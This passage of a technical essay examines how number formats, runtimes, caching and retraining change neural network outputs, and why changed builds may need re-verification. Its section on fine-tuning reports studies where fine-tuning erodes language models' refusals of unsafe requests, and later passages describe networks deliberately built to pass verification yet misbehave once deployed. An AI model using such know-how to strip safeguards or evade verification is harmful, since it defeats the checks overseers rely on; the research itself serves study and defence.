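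Runtimes also approximate functions such as exponentials, and two approximations of the same function may differ slightly. GELU, an activation function common in language models, has an exact form and a popular approximation based on the hyperbolic tangent. For an input of 1, the exact form gives 0.8413 and the approximation gives 0.8412. If a converter replaces one with the other, the output of every GELU layer changes slightly.

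### Integer rounding and saturation

An 8-bit network can give different outputs on different chips, because chips differ in how they round the 32-bit sums back to 8 bits and in how they handle a sum that does not fit. The order in which a chip adds the integers does not change the total unless something overflows.

Requantisation converts the sum back to 8 bits by multiplying it by a ratio of scales and rounding the result to an integer. A chip that rounds halves upwards stores 66.5 as 67, while one that rounds halves to the nearest even number, or drops the fraction, stores it as 66. *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7* (2021), an engineer's blog post about Android's neural network interface, reports that Android's tests accepted drivers whose quantised results were off by one step, or by three steps for MobileNet, where errors build up over many layers. Android had relaxed the tests after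 chipmakers objected. The post is old and second-hand, but with any such tolerance, a driver update could change a network's results after the team has finished testing and still pass the driver tests. In the braking detector's layer with a step of 0.02, three steps would be 0.06.

Saturation, which replaces a result that is too large with the largest value the integer can hold, can cause much larger errors. On x86 processors with the AVX2 or AVX-512 extensions, ONNX Runtime multiplies unsigned activations by signed weights using the VPMADDUBSW instruction, which multiplies two pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the products into a 16-bit integer. That integer cannot exceed 32,767. If the activations are 200 and 210 and the weights are 100 and 90, the correct sum is 38,900, but the instruction returns 32,767, which is 16% too low. Arm processors and x86 processors with the newer VNNI instructions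 do not have this problem. If the braking team tested on a recent laptop and shipped on an older industrial computer, its tests would not reveal the error.

According to ONNX Runtime's documentation, saturation generally has little effect on the final result. If accuracy drops a lot, the documentation suggests making the weights unsigned as well, or limiting them to 7 bits. With weights between −64 and 63, the largest possible sum has a magnitude of 2 × 255 × 64 = 32,640, which fits in a signed 16-bit integer. ONNX Runtime can also convert the weights to unsigned automatically, but this feature is off by default, according to the developers' note *x86/64 U8S8 Gemm Precision Fix*.

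Per-channel scales make saturation more likely because they map each channel's largest weight to the end of the integer range. According to ONNX Runtime's advice, engineers who use them on these older processors will generally need 7-bit weights too. Per-channel scales greatly improved MobileNet's accuracy in Krishnamoorthi's simulations, but on such a processor the same change could introduce a fault that a floating-point simulation would not show.

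### Builds that depend on timing

TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running networks on its GPUs, compiles a model into a file called an engine. For each layer, it times the available kernels (low-level GPU routines) and picks the fastest. NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* warns that other work on the GPU and changes in clock speed affect the timings, so two builds of the same model can contain different kernels. Different kernels may add numbers in different orders, though NVIDIA expects this to have a very small effect on the final result in most cases. *Precision Control* says that repeated builds will typically not give bit-identical results. To get the same kernels again, engineers can save TensorRT's choices in an editable timing cache and reuse them.

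A built engine gives the same output for the same input in the same environment, unless it contains layers that generate random numbers or some of the layers that write several values to the same place. The braking team should therefore test and archive the engine file it will ship. If it archives only the model and settings, it may be unable to reproduce the build it tested.

Archiving an engine does not help when the team has to rebuild it. By default, NVIDIA guarantees an engine only for the operating system, processor architecture, GPU model and TensorRT version that produced it. NVIDIA also tells users who rely on 8-bit calibration tables to make new ones for each new TensorRT version. An upgrade could change the activation ranges as well as the kernels, and the engineers might record the upgrade only as a software update.

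Older versions of TensorRT could also choose the precision of each layer. NVIDIA's *Algorithm Selection and Reproducible Builds*, which covers version 10, explains that a builder allowed to use 8-bit kernels would still pick a higher-precision kernel if that was faster or if no 8-bit kernel existed. Unless engineers chose the strictest setting, a layer that could not run at the requested precision caused only a warning. An "8-bit" detector might therefore contain 16-bit or 32-bit layers, and which layers these were could vary between GPUs.

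Since version 11.0, TensorRT has required the precision of every tensor to be specified in the model, which removes most of its freedom to choose the precision itself. A 32-bit layer may still run in a mode called TF32, which rounds the numbers to 16-bit precision before multiplying them. Engineers can turn TF32 off, but they can't force TensorRT to use it.

### When a tiny difference changes the answer

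Schlögl and colleagues' slides compare how pictures of clothing are classified on two Intel processors and one AMD processor. For one picture, the confidence in the label "Shirt" is 0.98742348 on the Intel processors and 0.98742346 on the AMD processor, which makes no practical difference. For another, the label is "Shirt" on the Intel processors, with a confidence of 0.50000011, but "Coat" on the AMD processor. Such label changes were rare across the 75 platforms, and the underlying numerical differences did not show up in test accuracy. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) describes the same pattern in medical imaging models, where a numerical difference is harmless as long as the margin is large.

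Attackers can deliberately search for inputs with small margins. BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, describes "Chimera examples", images crafted so that the same network classifies them differently depending on whether it runs on Intel's or NVIDIA's mathematical library. A low rate of changed classifications on ordinary test images is therefore little evidence that a network is secure.

Language models are more prone to drift than image classifiers because they choose one token (a word or part of a word) after another, and each choice affects the next. *Same Request, Different Answer* measured this drift for prefix caching, which lets a server reuse intermediate values from the part of a prompt it has already processed. Reuse would change nothing in exact arithmetic, but the server may have computed the stored values one token at a time, whereas recomputing them would process many tokens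 together and round differently.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested models on 80 tasks that required several rounds of tool use, always picking the highest-scoring token and sending one request at a time. With caching off, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability in all ten configurations. With caching on in llama.cpp, an open-source runtime, Qwen2.5-7B took a different course on 37.4% of tasks at 16 bits and on 82.5% at 4 bits. In vLLM, another runtime, caching changed the 16-bit model's course on 62.5% of tasks.

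The next table shows how many of the 4-bit build's token choices on llama.cpp changed when the server used its cache, grouped by margin.

| Margin without caching | Token choices | Changed by caching | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 0.03 to 0.1 | 33 | 14 | 42% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 90 | 22 | 24% |
| 0.3 to 1 | 246 | 20 | 8% |
| 1 to 3 | 629 | 4 | 0.6% |
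| Above 3 | 8,038 | 0 | 0% |

More than 99% of these choices had a margin above 0.1, yet most tasks still proceeded differently, because a single changed token could alter a tool call and everything that followed it.

Quantisation hardly increased the number of near-ties, but it increased the median shift that caching caused in the margin, from 0.028 at 16 bits to 0.16 at 4 bits. When the 4-bit weights were converted back to a 16-bit format, keeping their rounded values, and run with the 16-bit kernels, the share of tasks that changed fell from 81.9% to 33.4%. So most of the extra divergence came from llama.cpp's kernels for quantised weights, not from the rounded weights, and another runtime might behave differently.

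On 500 school maths problems, caching changed the 4-bit model's text in 45.4% of cases, but only 12 answers switched between right and wrong. Nine became right and three became wrong, a net gain that could easily be chance. But a claim that the model handled a particular test conversation safely might not hold in deployment if the server used its cache there and not in the test. The models solved too few of the tool-use tasks to show whether caching affects success on them.

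### Faults that change the function

*Ekka* (2026) classified 70 user reports of silent errors, meaning wrong or degraded output without a crash, in the runtimes vLLM and SGLang. About 19% came purely from floating-point drift, and the rest came from faults in the runtime, its version of the model or its kernels. Users rarely report harmless drift, so the sample can't show how common drift is.

Converters cause some of these faults when they handle an operator differently from the training software, as with the padding rules of Keras and PyTorch. *Scalpel* (2025), which tested software for running networks in cars, found that mismatched parameters after conversion led to inconsistent outputs and to NaN ("not a number"), the floating-point value for undefined results. These errors do not depend on small margins, because a detector with misplaced padding computes a different function from the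 trained one on every frame.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a compiler fault in a large commercial service. In December 2024, the company's engineers found that its language model, Claude, occasionally dropped the most probable token when it ran on Google's TPU chips with settings that should always have selected that token. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but by default the compiler, XLA, could raise some operations to 32 bits to save time. Steps that should have agreed on which token was most probable therefore ran at different precisions.

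As a simplified example, suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.4010, which the 16-bit format rounds to 0.4004. A step that keeps only the tokens that reach the maximum probability discards this token if it compares the rounded 0.4004 with the unrounded 0.4010.

The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a separate compiler bug. The bug sometimes caused approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens, to return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Its behaviour also depended on which operations ran before approximate top-k and even on whether debugging tools were in use.

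Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5, and rolled back the change for that model on 4 September. It suspected that the bug also affected some requests to two other models. The postmortem doesn't report what share of requests this bug affected, and its figures of 0.8%, and 16% in the worst hour, are for an unrelated routing error. Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A correction to the arithmetic had exposed the bug, so a team that retested only after changes it expected to be harmful would not have retested after this correction.

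A model file may also be faulty before any runtime loads it. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 model files from the official library of Ollama, a program for running language models locally. Seven files (2.3%) were non-functional. Six of them solved none of 164 programming tasks, and the other solved six. All seven contained small models quantised to roughly 2 or 3 bits per weight. They did not crash, and one answered a simple task with a fluent introduction, a function header and a description, but no working code.

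Patodiya had first reported several of these files as defective conversions. She then rebuilt five of them from the original weights, using the recipe indicated in their metadata, and every tensor matched. The five files also failed on both NVIDIA and Apple GPUs. They failed because the recipe quantised the weights without calibration data. With calibration, the 2-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved between 106 and 113 tasks, up from 0. The smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model still worked with the same uncalibrated recipe. A team that checked only whether each file had been correctly produced from its source and recipe would have approved all five.

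Two files from another source lacked a chat template, the text format used to give a model its instructions. The runtime therefore used a generic format instead, and the files solved 16 and 18 of the 164 tasks. With the right template, they solved 98 and 101. Each file's weights were the same in both tests, so a record of the build should include the template.

### What deterministic execution costs

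Execution is deterministic if a build always returns exactly the same output for the same input. Engineers can achieve this by fixing the kernels and the order of operations, though this usually makes execution somewhat slower.

A deterministic TensorRT engine can give the same input different outputs depending on its position in the batch and the other inputs in the batch. NVIDIA offers a build option that prevents this for the operations it covers. An engine built with this option can't have more than one profile (settings for different input sizes), and NVIDIA warns that it may run more slowly, especially when input sizes vary.

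Turning off prefix caching on a language model server restored exact repetition in every test in *Same Request, Different Answer*, but it makes long tasks slower and more expensive. The paper cites an evaluation in which caching cut costs by 41 to 80% and the wait for the first token by 13 to 31%. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the throughput gain from caching ranged from none to more than fivefold, depending on how much of each prompt the server could reuse. SGLang has an optional deterministic mode that still allows caching with two of its three attention backends (the sets of kernels that relate tokens to one another). Its published speed tests ran with the cache off, so they don't measure how much deterministic mode slows the server when caching is on.

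A deterministic build gives the same output whenever it runs the same input, but a different build may give a different output. *Same Request, Different Answer* reports a test that restored the cache to a known state before each of 100 maths problems. The model then repeated its answers exactly, both with the cache and without it, but the cached and uncached answers differed from each other on 2 problems at 16 bits, 43 at 8 bits, 43 at 4 bits and 60 at 3 bits. Faults can also be deterministic. An outside tester who ran one of Patodiya's broken files got the same useless output every time.

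Determinism would still let the braking team replay the frames before an accident and see exactly what the detector computed. The team could also treat any changed output on an archived set of images as a sign that the build had changed. But switching to deterministic kernels would itself change the build, and slower kernels might make the detector miss its deadline, so the team would have to measure the worst-case execution time again.

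## How retraining differs from changing the number format

Quantisation and recompilation are meant to reproduce an existing function. The result can be poor, as it was for the 8-bit MobileNets, but engineers can run any input through both builds, labelled or not, and count every difference as an error. Retraining produces a new function, and some of its answers are supposed to differ from the old ones. A difference on an unlabelled image could therefore be a correction or a new fault. Ordinary training also does nothing to preserve the answers that should stay the same.

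### Equal scores, different networks

Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the data in a random order, both determined by a random seed, the number that initialises the random number generator. Yan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 twice on the same ImageNet data. The two copies had error rates of 30.24% and 30.29%, but the second misclassified some images that the first had got right, amounting to 6.44% of all test images. At that rate, the braking team would find 644 negative flips among its 10,000 images after retraining with no deliberate changes.

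Negative flips can occur even between networks fine-tuned from the same weights. Fine-tuning means training an existing network further, usually on a smaller, more specific dataset. When Yan and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of one pretrained network to recognise species, 7.77% of the test images were negative flips.

Retrained networks can differ more on inputs unlike the test set. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many networks that score equally well on held-out data from the training source. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard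 deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on corrupted ones, so picking the seed with the best test result would not reliably have picked the most robust network.

Pairs of these networks disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary images from 113 classes. On ObjectNet, which shows objects from the same classes in unusual positions and settings, they disagreed on 50.9%.

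D'Amour and colleagues found the same effect in a network that detects eye disease caused by diabetes. They fine-tuned ten copies with different seeds and tested them on 287 photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' scores varied more on these photographs than on the standard test set. Although the sample was small, the difference was larger than chance would easily explain.

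A retrained braking detector could match the old network's miss rate on the 10,000 images and still do much worse in snow. If the safety argument relies on a snow test of the old network, the new network's score on those images cannot replace that test.

### Negative flips between versions

Researchers had studied changed predictions before the term "negative flip" existed. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, trace the idea to work on predictive churn in 2016. Churn counts all changed predictions, including corrections. Yan and colleagues separated out the harmful changes and measured them for several kinds of update to ImageNet classifiers:

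| What changed | Old error rate | New error rate | Negative flips, share of all test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the training run | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| A larger network | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% |
| Twice as many images per class | 28.58% | 23.65% | 3.98% |
| 1,000 classes instead of 500 | 19.30% | 23.65% | 8.05% |

Better networks and more data reduced the flips but did not remove them. Adding classes caused more flips than changing the seed. Ricci and colleagues explain that each new class takes up room between the existing ones, which shrinks their margins.

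New versions of language models also get some questions wrong that the old versions got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The next table shows results for two of their six benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions) and GSM8K (school maths). Its flip rates are shares of the answers the old version got right, so they are higher than they would be on Yan and colleagues' scale.

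| Update | MMLU-Pro accuracy, points | MMLU-Pro right answers lost | GSM8K accuracy, points | GSM8K right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 | 29.3% | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% |

In the first row, Qwen3 wrongly answered 365 of the 1,245 MMLU-Pro questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. That is 12.2% of all 3,000 questions, even though the update raised overall accuracy. Some of these losses are probably noise. The models had to answer without working through the question, and the old versions got only 28% to 42% right, so many of their correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Lucky guesses are less likely to explain the maths results, because a model rarely guesses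 the right number.

Margins predict flips less reliably after retraining than after a change of runtime. In the prefix-caching experiment, the cache changed no token choice that had a large margin. Sheng and Lu tested whether the old model's low confidence predicted which answers an update would break. On a scale where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is random ranking, confidence scored between 0.74 and 0.84 on MMLU-Pro, but between 0.44 and 0.64 on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. A team that rechecked only the old model's low-confidence answers could therefore miss many of the answers that retraining broke. The HumanEval figures are rough because each update broke only 10 to 17 solutions.

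### Training for consistency with the old network

Developers can make the new network imitate the old one while it learns. Yan and colleagues proposed focal distillation, which adds a penalty for each training image:

penalty = (α + β·c) × D

Here D is the distance between the two networks' scores, and c is 1 if the old network classified the image correctly and 0 if it did not. With α = 1 and β = 5, the penalty for a given distance is six times as large when the old network was right as when it was wrong. This leaves the new network freer to correct the old one's mistakes.

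In the test where only the training run changed, focal distillation cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% and raised the error rate from 30.29% to 30.47%. Ordinary distillation (β = 0) did worse on both measures, with 3.90% negative flips and a 31.12% error rate. Setting β too high, at 20, raised negative flips to 6.94% and the error rate to 33.55%.

The benefit was smaller for larger updates. When the network was replaced with a larger one, flips fell from 4.89% to 2.90%, but about half a point of the 4.4-point accuracy gain was lost. When the number of classes doubled, flips fell only from 8.05% to 7.07%.

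Averaging the scores of 16 networks in both the old and new versions reduced flips to 1.70% without raising the error rate. But all 16 networks must run on every image, and a car's processor may not finish before the braking deadline.

Ricci and colleagues developed a method for adding classes to a trained network. If the braking team adds a third class, "animal", to its detector, the method adds a fixed bonus to the animal score during training. To classify an obstacle image correctly, the network must then give "obstacle" a score that exceeds the original animal score by more than the bonus, so it learns a wider margin for obstacles. The wider margin remains when the team removes the bonus to run the detector. However, the network learns the new class less well, so the method also trains a separate new network and distils from both that network and the old one.

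On ImageNet, one variant of the method reduced flips from 9.15% to 6.09% and left the overall error rate almost unchanged, at 32.76% compared with 32.88%. A variant with slightly fewer flips, 6.02%, raised the error rate to 34.12%. Ricci and colleagues show that a team can avoid only about a third of the flips by training an extra network.

Some methods start from a maximum flip rate. The one in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) relaxes this limit into an extra training term, because the strict version is hard to optimise directly. The extra term penalises flips but doesn't guarantee that their rate stays within the limit, so the team still has to count them, which it can do only on labelled inputs.

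### Quantisation-aware training is retraining

A release note may call a build "the 8-bit version" of a network whether the engineers rounded the finished weights or produced new ones through quantisation-aware training.

*Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) reports that quantisation-aware training can leave a language model with the same validation loss as the original but a significantly different output distribution. The paper describes this training as "effectively acting as an additional post-training stage", where post-training is the tuning that shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training.

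The loss can stay the same because it depends only on the probability of the correct token. Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two wrong tokens 0.4 and 0.1, and the new model swaps the probabilities of the two wrong tokens. The loss is 0.69 for both models, but the swap matters for safety if one wrong token begins a harmless mistake and the other a dangerous one.

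The paper's alternative, quantisation-aware distillation, trains the quantised model to match the original's whole distribution. Its loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and about 0.42 for the two in the example. The paper finds that this keeps the model close to the original. *QATFactory* (2026), a framework for such training, also uses the original model as a fixed teacher, and freezes parts such as the embeddings and normalisation layers to keep the quantised model's behaviour aligned with it. Both methods restore a fixed training target, but they train the model to match it only on the distillation data.

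### Old calibration on new weights

Suppose the braking team retrains its detector and reuses the old build script, with the activation ranges from the last calibration. One activation that peaked at 6 in the old network reaches 9 in the new one on the same images. The scale still stops at 6, so the 8-bit build turns 6.5, 8 and 9 all into 6. If the new network recognises an obstacle when this activation exceeds 7, the 8-bit build will never recognise one that way, even though the floating-point network would pass every test.

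The opposite error is milder. If the activation now peaks at 2, nothing clips, but the values use only 85 of the 255 steps and are rounded three times as coarsely as necessary. Recalibrating on the new network corrects both errors. Weight scales are less likely to be out of date, because the conversion tool can read the new weights directly.

Recomputing the quantisation ranges after retraining may not be enough if the scheme itself no longer suits the weights. *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* (2026) compared small language models that learned from a larger one in different ways. Plain rounding of the weights to 3 bits raised the loss of the conventionally trained model by 6.2 nats, which divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 500. For two models trained on blended inputs, the loss rose by 1.2 and 1.5 nats, which divides that probability by about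 3 and 4.5. The gap persisted between checkpoints with equal loss in full precision, so full-precision loss could not have predicted it. Quantisation methods that compensate for rounding error removed most of the gap. These results suggest that a quantisation recipe tested on one set of weights may fail on the next, although the experiment did not reuse one network's settings on another.

Retraining can also make the runtime monitor's threshold meaningless. An engineer can swap two channels of a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing the network's outputs, so nothing ensures that a network trained from a new seed will have the same feature in the same channel. After requantisation, the monitored channel still represents roughly the same feature on a slightly different scale, but after retraining from scratch it may represent a different feature, in which case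 no adjustment of the threshold would help.

### Fine-tuning and the loss of safety training

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but later fine-tuning for another purpose can undo some of that training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two general question-and-answer datasets with no safety-related questions. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests and used another model to judge whether each reply helped. In every case, fine-tuning substantially increased the share of unsafe requests the model fulfilled.

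The result also depended on the random seed. After four passes through the same data, one copy of a Llama model might fulfil 73% of the unsafe requests and another 82%. A safety score for one fine-tuned copy therefore only approximates the score of another copy trained with the same script.

To find the cause, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions but replaced the human answers with ones written by the Llama model itself. Fine-tuning on these did far less harm. The content of the answers therefore seems to matter more than the mechanics of fine-tuning, which in both cases included loading the model in 4 bits. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that models became easier to attack after fine-tuning on maths, sentiment or code, and treats the loss as a form of forgetting. One explanation listed in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) is that safety training mainly affects the first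 few tokens of a reply. If fine-tuning makes the model less likely to open with a refusal, it would have little tendency to refuse later in the reply.

The loss of safety from retraining varies greatly. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a clean general dataset and measured a harmful score of 3.07% on a different set of attacks. When 5% of the training samples were harmful, the score was 40.38%.

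Tan and colleagues propose restoring the safety training during 8-bit quantisation. They found that harmless and harmful requests produce clearly separate activations in the original model, and that fine-tuning blurs the separation. For each layer, they fit a linear rule that separates the two kinds of activation in the original model. They then quantise the fine-tuned model and train the clipping limits and scaling factors to match the fine-tuned model's activations on harmless requests. On harmful requests, they train them to move the activations further to the harmful side of the rule, where the original model would refuse.

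With 5% harmful training data, this process reduced the harmful score from 40.38% to 7.88%. With clean data, the score fell from 3.07% to 0.77%. Average task accuracy across all the data mixtures dropped from 47.88% to 47.19%. The process added 1.4 GPU hours to the 14.5 spent fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model. Tan and colleagues tested models of up to 9 billion parameters. Their main safety results come from one set of attack prompts, so protection against other attacks is uncertain.

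The quantisation in this method deliberately changes the fine-tuned model's answers to harmful requests, so it no longer approximates that model. It would be wrong to argue that the 8-bit build is safe because it stays close to the fine-tuned model, since it does not stay close on those requests and would not be safe if it did. If an engineer later replaced this quantisation with a standard 8-bit scheme, the new build might match the fine-tuned model more closely and lose the restored refusals.

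## The view that every changed build must be verified again

Researchers in formal verification, who prove properties of software mathematically, have made the strongest case for treating every changed build as unverified. A proof about a network applies to one function from inputs to outputs. If an engineer changes how the network rounds its numbers, the device computes a different function, which the proof does not cover.

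*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) distinguishes a network from its interpretation. The network is a list of layers and weights, and the interpretation is the function they compute under a given arithmetic. The same weights therefore give one function in exact real arithmetic, another in 32-bit floating point and another in 8-bit integers. A property that holds under one interpretation may fail under another, so the claim "the detector is robust" is incomplete unless it specifies the arithmetic.

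The argument applies to tests as well. The braking team measured its miss rate by running one build on 10,000 images. The next build would probably give the same answer on most of them, but the team can find the exceptions only by running the images again.

### Why more bits do not guarantee a robust build

Verifying only the coarsest build saves work but does not establish that finer builds are robust. An 8-bit detector may fail even if the 6-bit one is robust, although the 8-bit one is usually closer to the reference model. In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) showed that a build can be robust when both a coarser and a finer build are not, and can fail when both of the others are robust.

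The cause is visible in the rounding of a single number, 5/16, or 0.3125:

| Fractional bits | Step | 5/16 in steps | Rounded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.625 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1.25 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 2.5 | 3/8 |

(The last row is a tie, which the example rounds up.) Suppose 5/16 is the obstacle score and the car brakes when the score is above 0.3. The car brakes with one fractional bit, fails to brake with two, and brakes again with three. The two-bit value is closer to 5/16 than the one-bit value, but it is rounded down to below the threshold. If the frame were clear, only the two-bit build would be right.

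Giacobbe and colleagues also built a small network in which this happens on hardware that drops the extra digits. One path through it halves the input, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 3/2. For an input of 3/2, exact arithmetic gives 3/4, then 1/4, then 3/8. With one fractional bit, the 3/4 drops to 1/2, the subtraction gives 1/2, and the product of 3/4 drops to 1/2. With two bits, the first two steps are exact and the final 3/8 drops to 1/4. With three bits, every step is exact, so the outputs for one, two and three bits are again 1/2, 1/4 and 3/8. Dropping digits can only lower a positive number, but the subtraction turns the first error into an increase, so errors in different layers can push the output in opposite directions.

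A robustness claim is false if the network's decision reverses for even one input in the region the claim covers. Proving the claim for the 6-bit and 10-bit builds would therefore not prove it for the 8-bit build in between.

The rounding rule can matter as much as the number of bits. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, give the example of a network that computes ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂), whose output must never fall below 2.7. For the input (0.749, 0.498), exact arithmetic gives 2.745. With six fractional bits, if the hardware rounds both inputs down to a multiple of 1/64, the output is about 2.69, which breaks the requirement. Rounding to the nearest multiple instead makes the inputs 0.75 and 0.5 and the output 2.75, which is acceptable. A build record that said only "six fractional bits" would not show which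 rounding rule was used.

### How often proofs about the reference model were wrong

Giacobbe and colleagues measured how often this happens in a trained network. They trained an 890-neuron classifier of handwritten digits in floating point, then quantised it after training into builds of 6 to 10 bits. For each of 300 test images, they checked whether changing each pixel by at most one or two grey levels could make the network misclassify the image. They checked the original network in exact real arithmetic with Reluplex, an existing verifier, and the quantised builds with a new method that models integer arithmetic bit by bit. They obtained an answer for every version of the network on 244 of the images.

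| Build | Reference robust, build not | Build robust, reference not | Accuracy on undisturbed images | Robust images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 25.0% | 3.3% | 73.4% | 69.7% |
| 7 bits | 6.6% | 1.6% | 91.8% | 86.5% |
| 8 bits | 2.9% | 0.4% | 92.2% | 88.9% |
| 9 bits | 0.4% | 0.4% | 94.3% | 91.4% |
| 10 bits | 0.4% | 0.4% | 95.5% | 91.4% |
| Reference model | not applicable | not applicable | 94.7% | 91.4% |

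The most striking figure, 25% at 6 bits, overstates the case because an ordinary accuracy test would have rejected that build. Its accuracy had already fallen to 73.4%, and its share of robust images was only 3.7 points lower, so most of the false proofs probably concerned images that the build misread even without any disturbance.

At 10 bits the effect is tiny but harder to notice. Accuracy was slightly higher than the reference model's, and the share of robust images was identical. Yet one image that had been proved robust for the reference model was not robust in the 10-bit build. Another had become robust, which kept the total the same, just as corrections can hide negative flips in an accuracy score. Those who think old evidence usually carries over could point out that the two versions agreed on 242 of 244 images. Defenders of re-verification would answer that a proof is supposed to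 rule out exceptions, and that Giacobbe and colleagues found these two only by verifying the 10-bit build.

Some images were robust at 7 bits but open to attack at 9 and 10 bits, so the reversals also occur in networks not designed to show them. Of the attacks that fooled the reference model, 20% failed on the 10-bit build, so a team that replayed its old attacks on each new build could underestimate how vulnerable that build was.

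Average robustness can still follow a simple trend. *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that with quantisation-aware training, extra bits could greatly improve robustness while accuracy stayed about the same. That would help a team choose a bit width, but the team could not use it to determine whether a particular image was robust in a particular build.

The problem extends beyond robustness. Giacobbe and colleagues also trained a network to predict students' maths scores, from 0 to 100, using personal details such as gender and parents' education. They computed the largest possible difference between its predictions for two students identical except for gender.

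| Build | Largest gender gap, points | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 22 | 4.46% |
| 7 bits | 17 | 4.14% |
| 8 bits | 16 | 4.37% |
| 9 bits | 15 | 4.38% |
| 10 bits | 15 | 4.59% |

The test error hardly changed, and was highest for one of the two builds with the smallest gap. A safety or fairness argument with a limit of 20 points would hold for the 7-bit build and fail for the 6-bit one, and the average error would not reveal the difference. Because the inputs were all discrete, a team could probably have found the gap without a solver by trying every combination of input values, but it would still have had to do this for each build.

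### Proofs that are sound on paper but not on the device

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true really is true. Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A theoretically sound verifier's results hold for the network in exact real arithmetic, even though the verifier itself computes in floating point. A practically sound verifier's results hold for every output the deployed network can produce, given its rounding and order of operations. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness.

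Many verifiers use interval arithmetic. They replace each number with a lower and an upper bound, carry the bounds through the network, and round the lower bound down and the upper bound up after each step. The final interval always contains the exact result, but the result the device computes may lie outside it.

Suppose a machine keeps three significant decimal digits, and a score is the sum of 100 and five contributions of 0.4. The exact score is 102. A verifier that adds the small numbers first gets 2.0, then 102. No step needs rounding, so its lower and upper bounds are both 102, and it correctly proves that the exact score is above 101. A processor that starts from 100 and adds the contributions one at a time gets 100.4 at each step and rounds it back to 100. Its final output is 100, so the score computed on the device is not above 101.

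The interval would have been reliable if the verifier had used the processor's order and precision. When the order is unknown or varies between runs, the verifier needs to find the orders that give the lowest and highest results. Szász and colleagues show that adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always give the lowest result, and they suspect that the general problem is intractable.

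They also showed that someone could deliberately build a network that passes verification and misbehaves once deployed, and that all eight verifiers they tested were vulnerable to this. This matters most for networks from untrusted suppliers. The result does not show how often an honestly trained network violates a property that was proved for it. Schlögl and colleagues found that labels rarely changed across the 75 platforms they compared, which suggests that such violations are uncommon for ordinary inputs.

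The file that a verifier reads is another weak point. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, note that current verifiers work on a translation of the network into ONNX, a format with no formal definition of what its operations compute. The ONNX documentation described convolution in a single sentence and referred readers to other software's manuals for some other operations. A working group has begun to write a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems. Until the operations are exactly defined, a verifier and a runtime can interpret the same file differently, as Keras and PyTorch did with padding. Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that engineers should ideally verify the program that runs instead of an idealised description of it.

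### How exact verification works and what it costs

Bit-exact verification models every operation of the integer build. Giacobbe and colleagues wrote the multiplications, sums, shifts and clamps as formulas over strings of bits, then added the conditions that the input lies within the permitted distance of the sample image and that the answer is wrong. They passed these formulas to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical formulas. If the solver finds such values, they are an attack. If it proves that none exist, the build is robust within that distance of the image.

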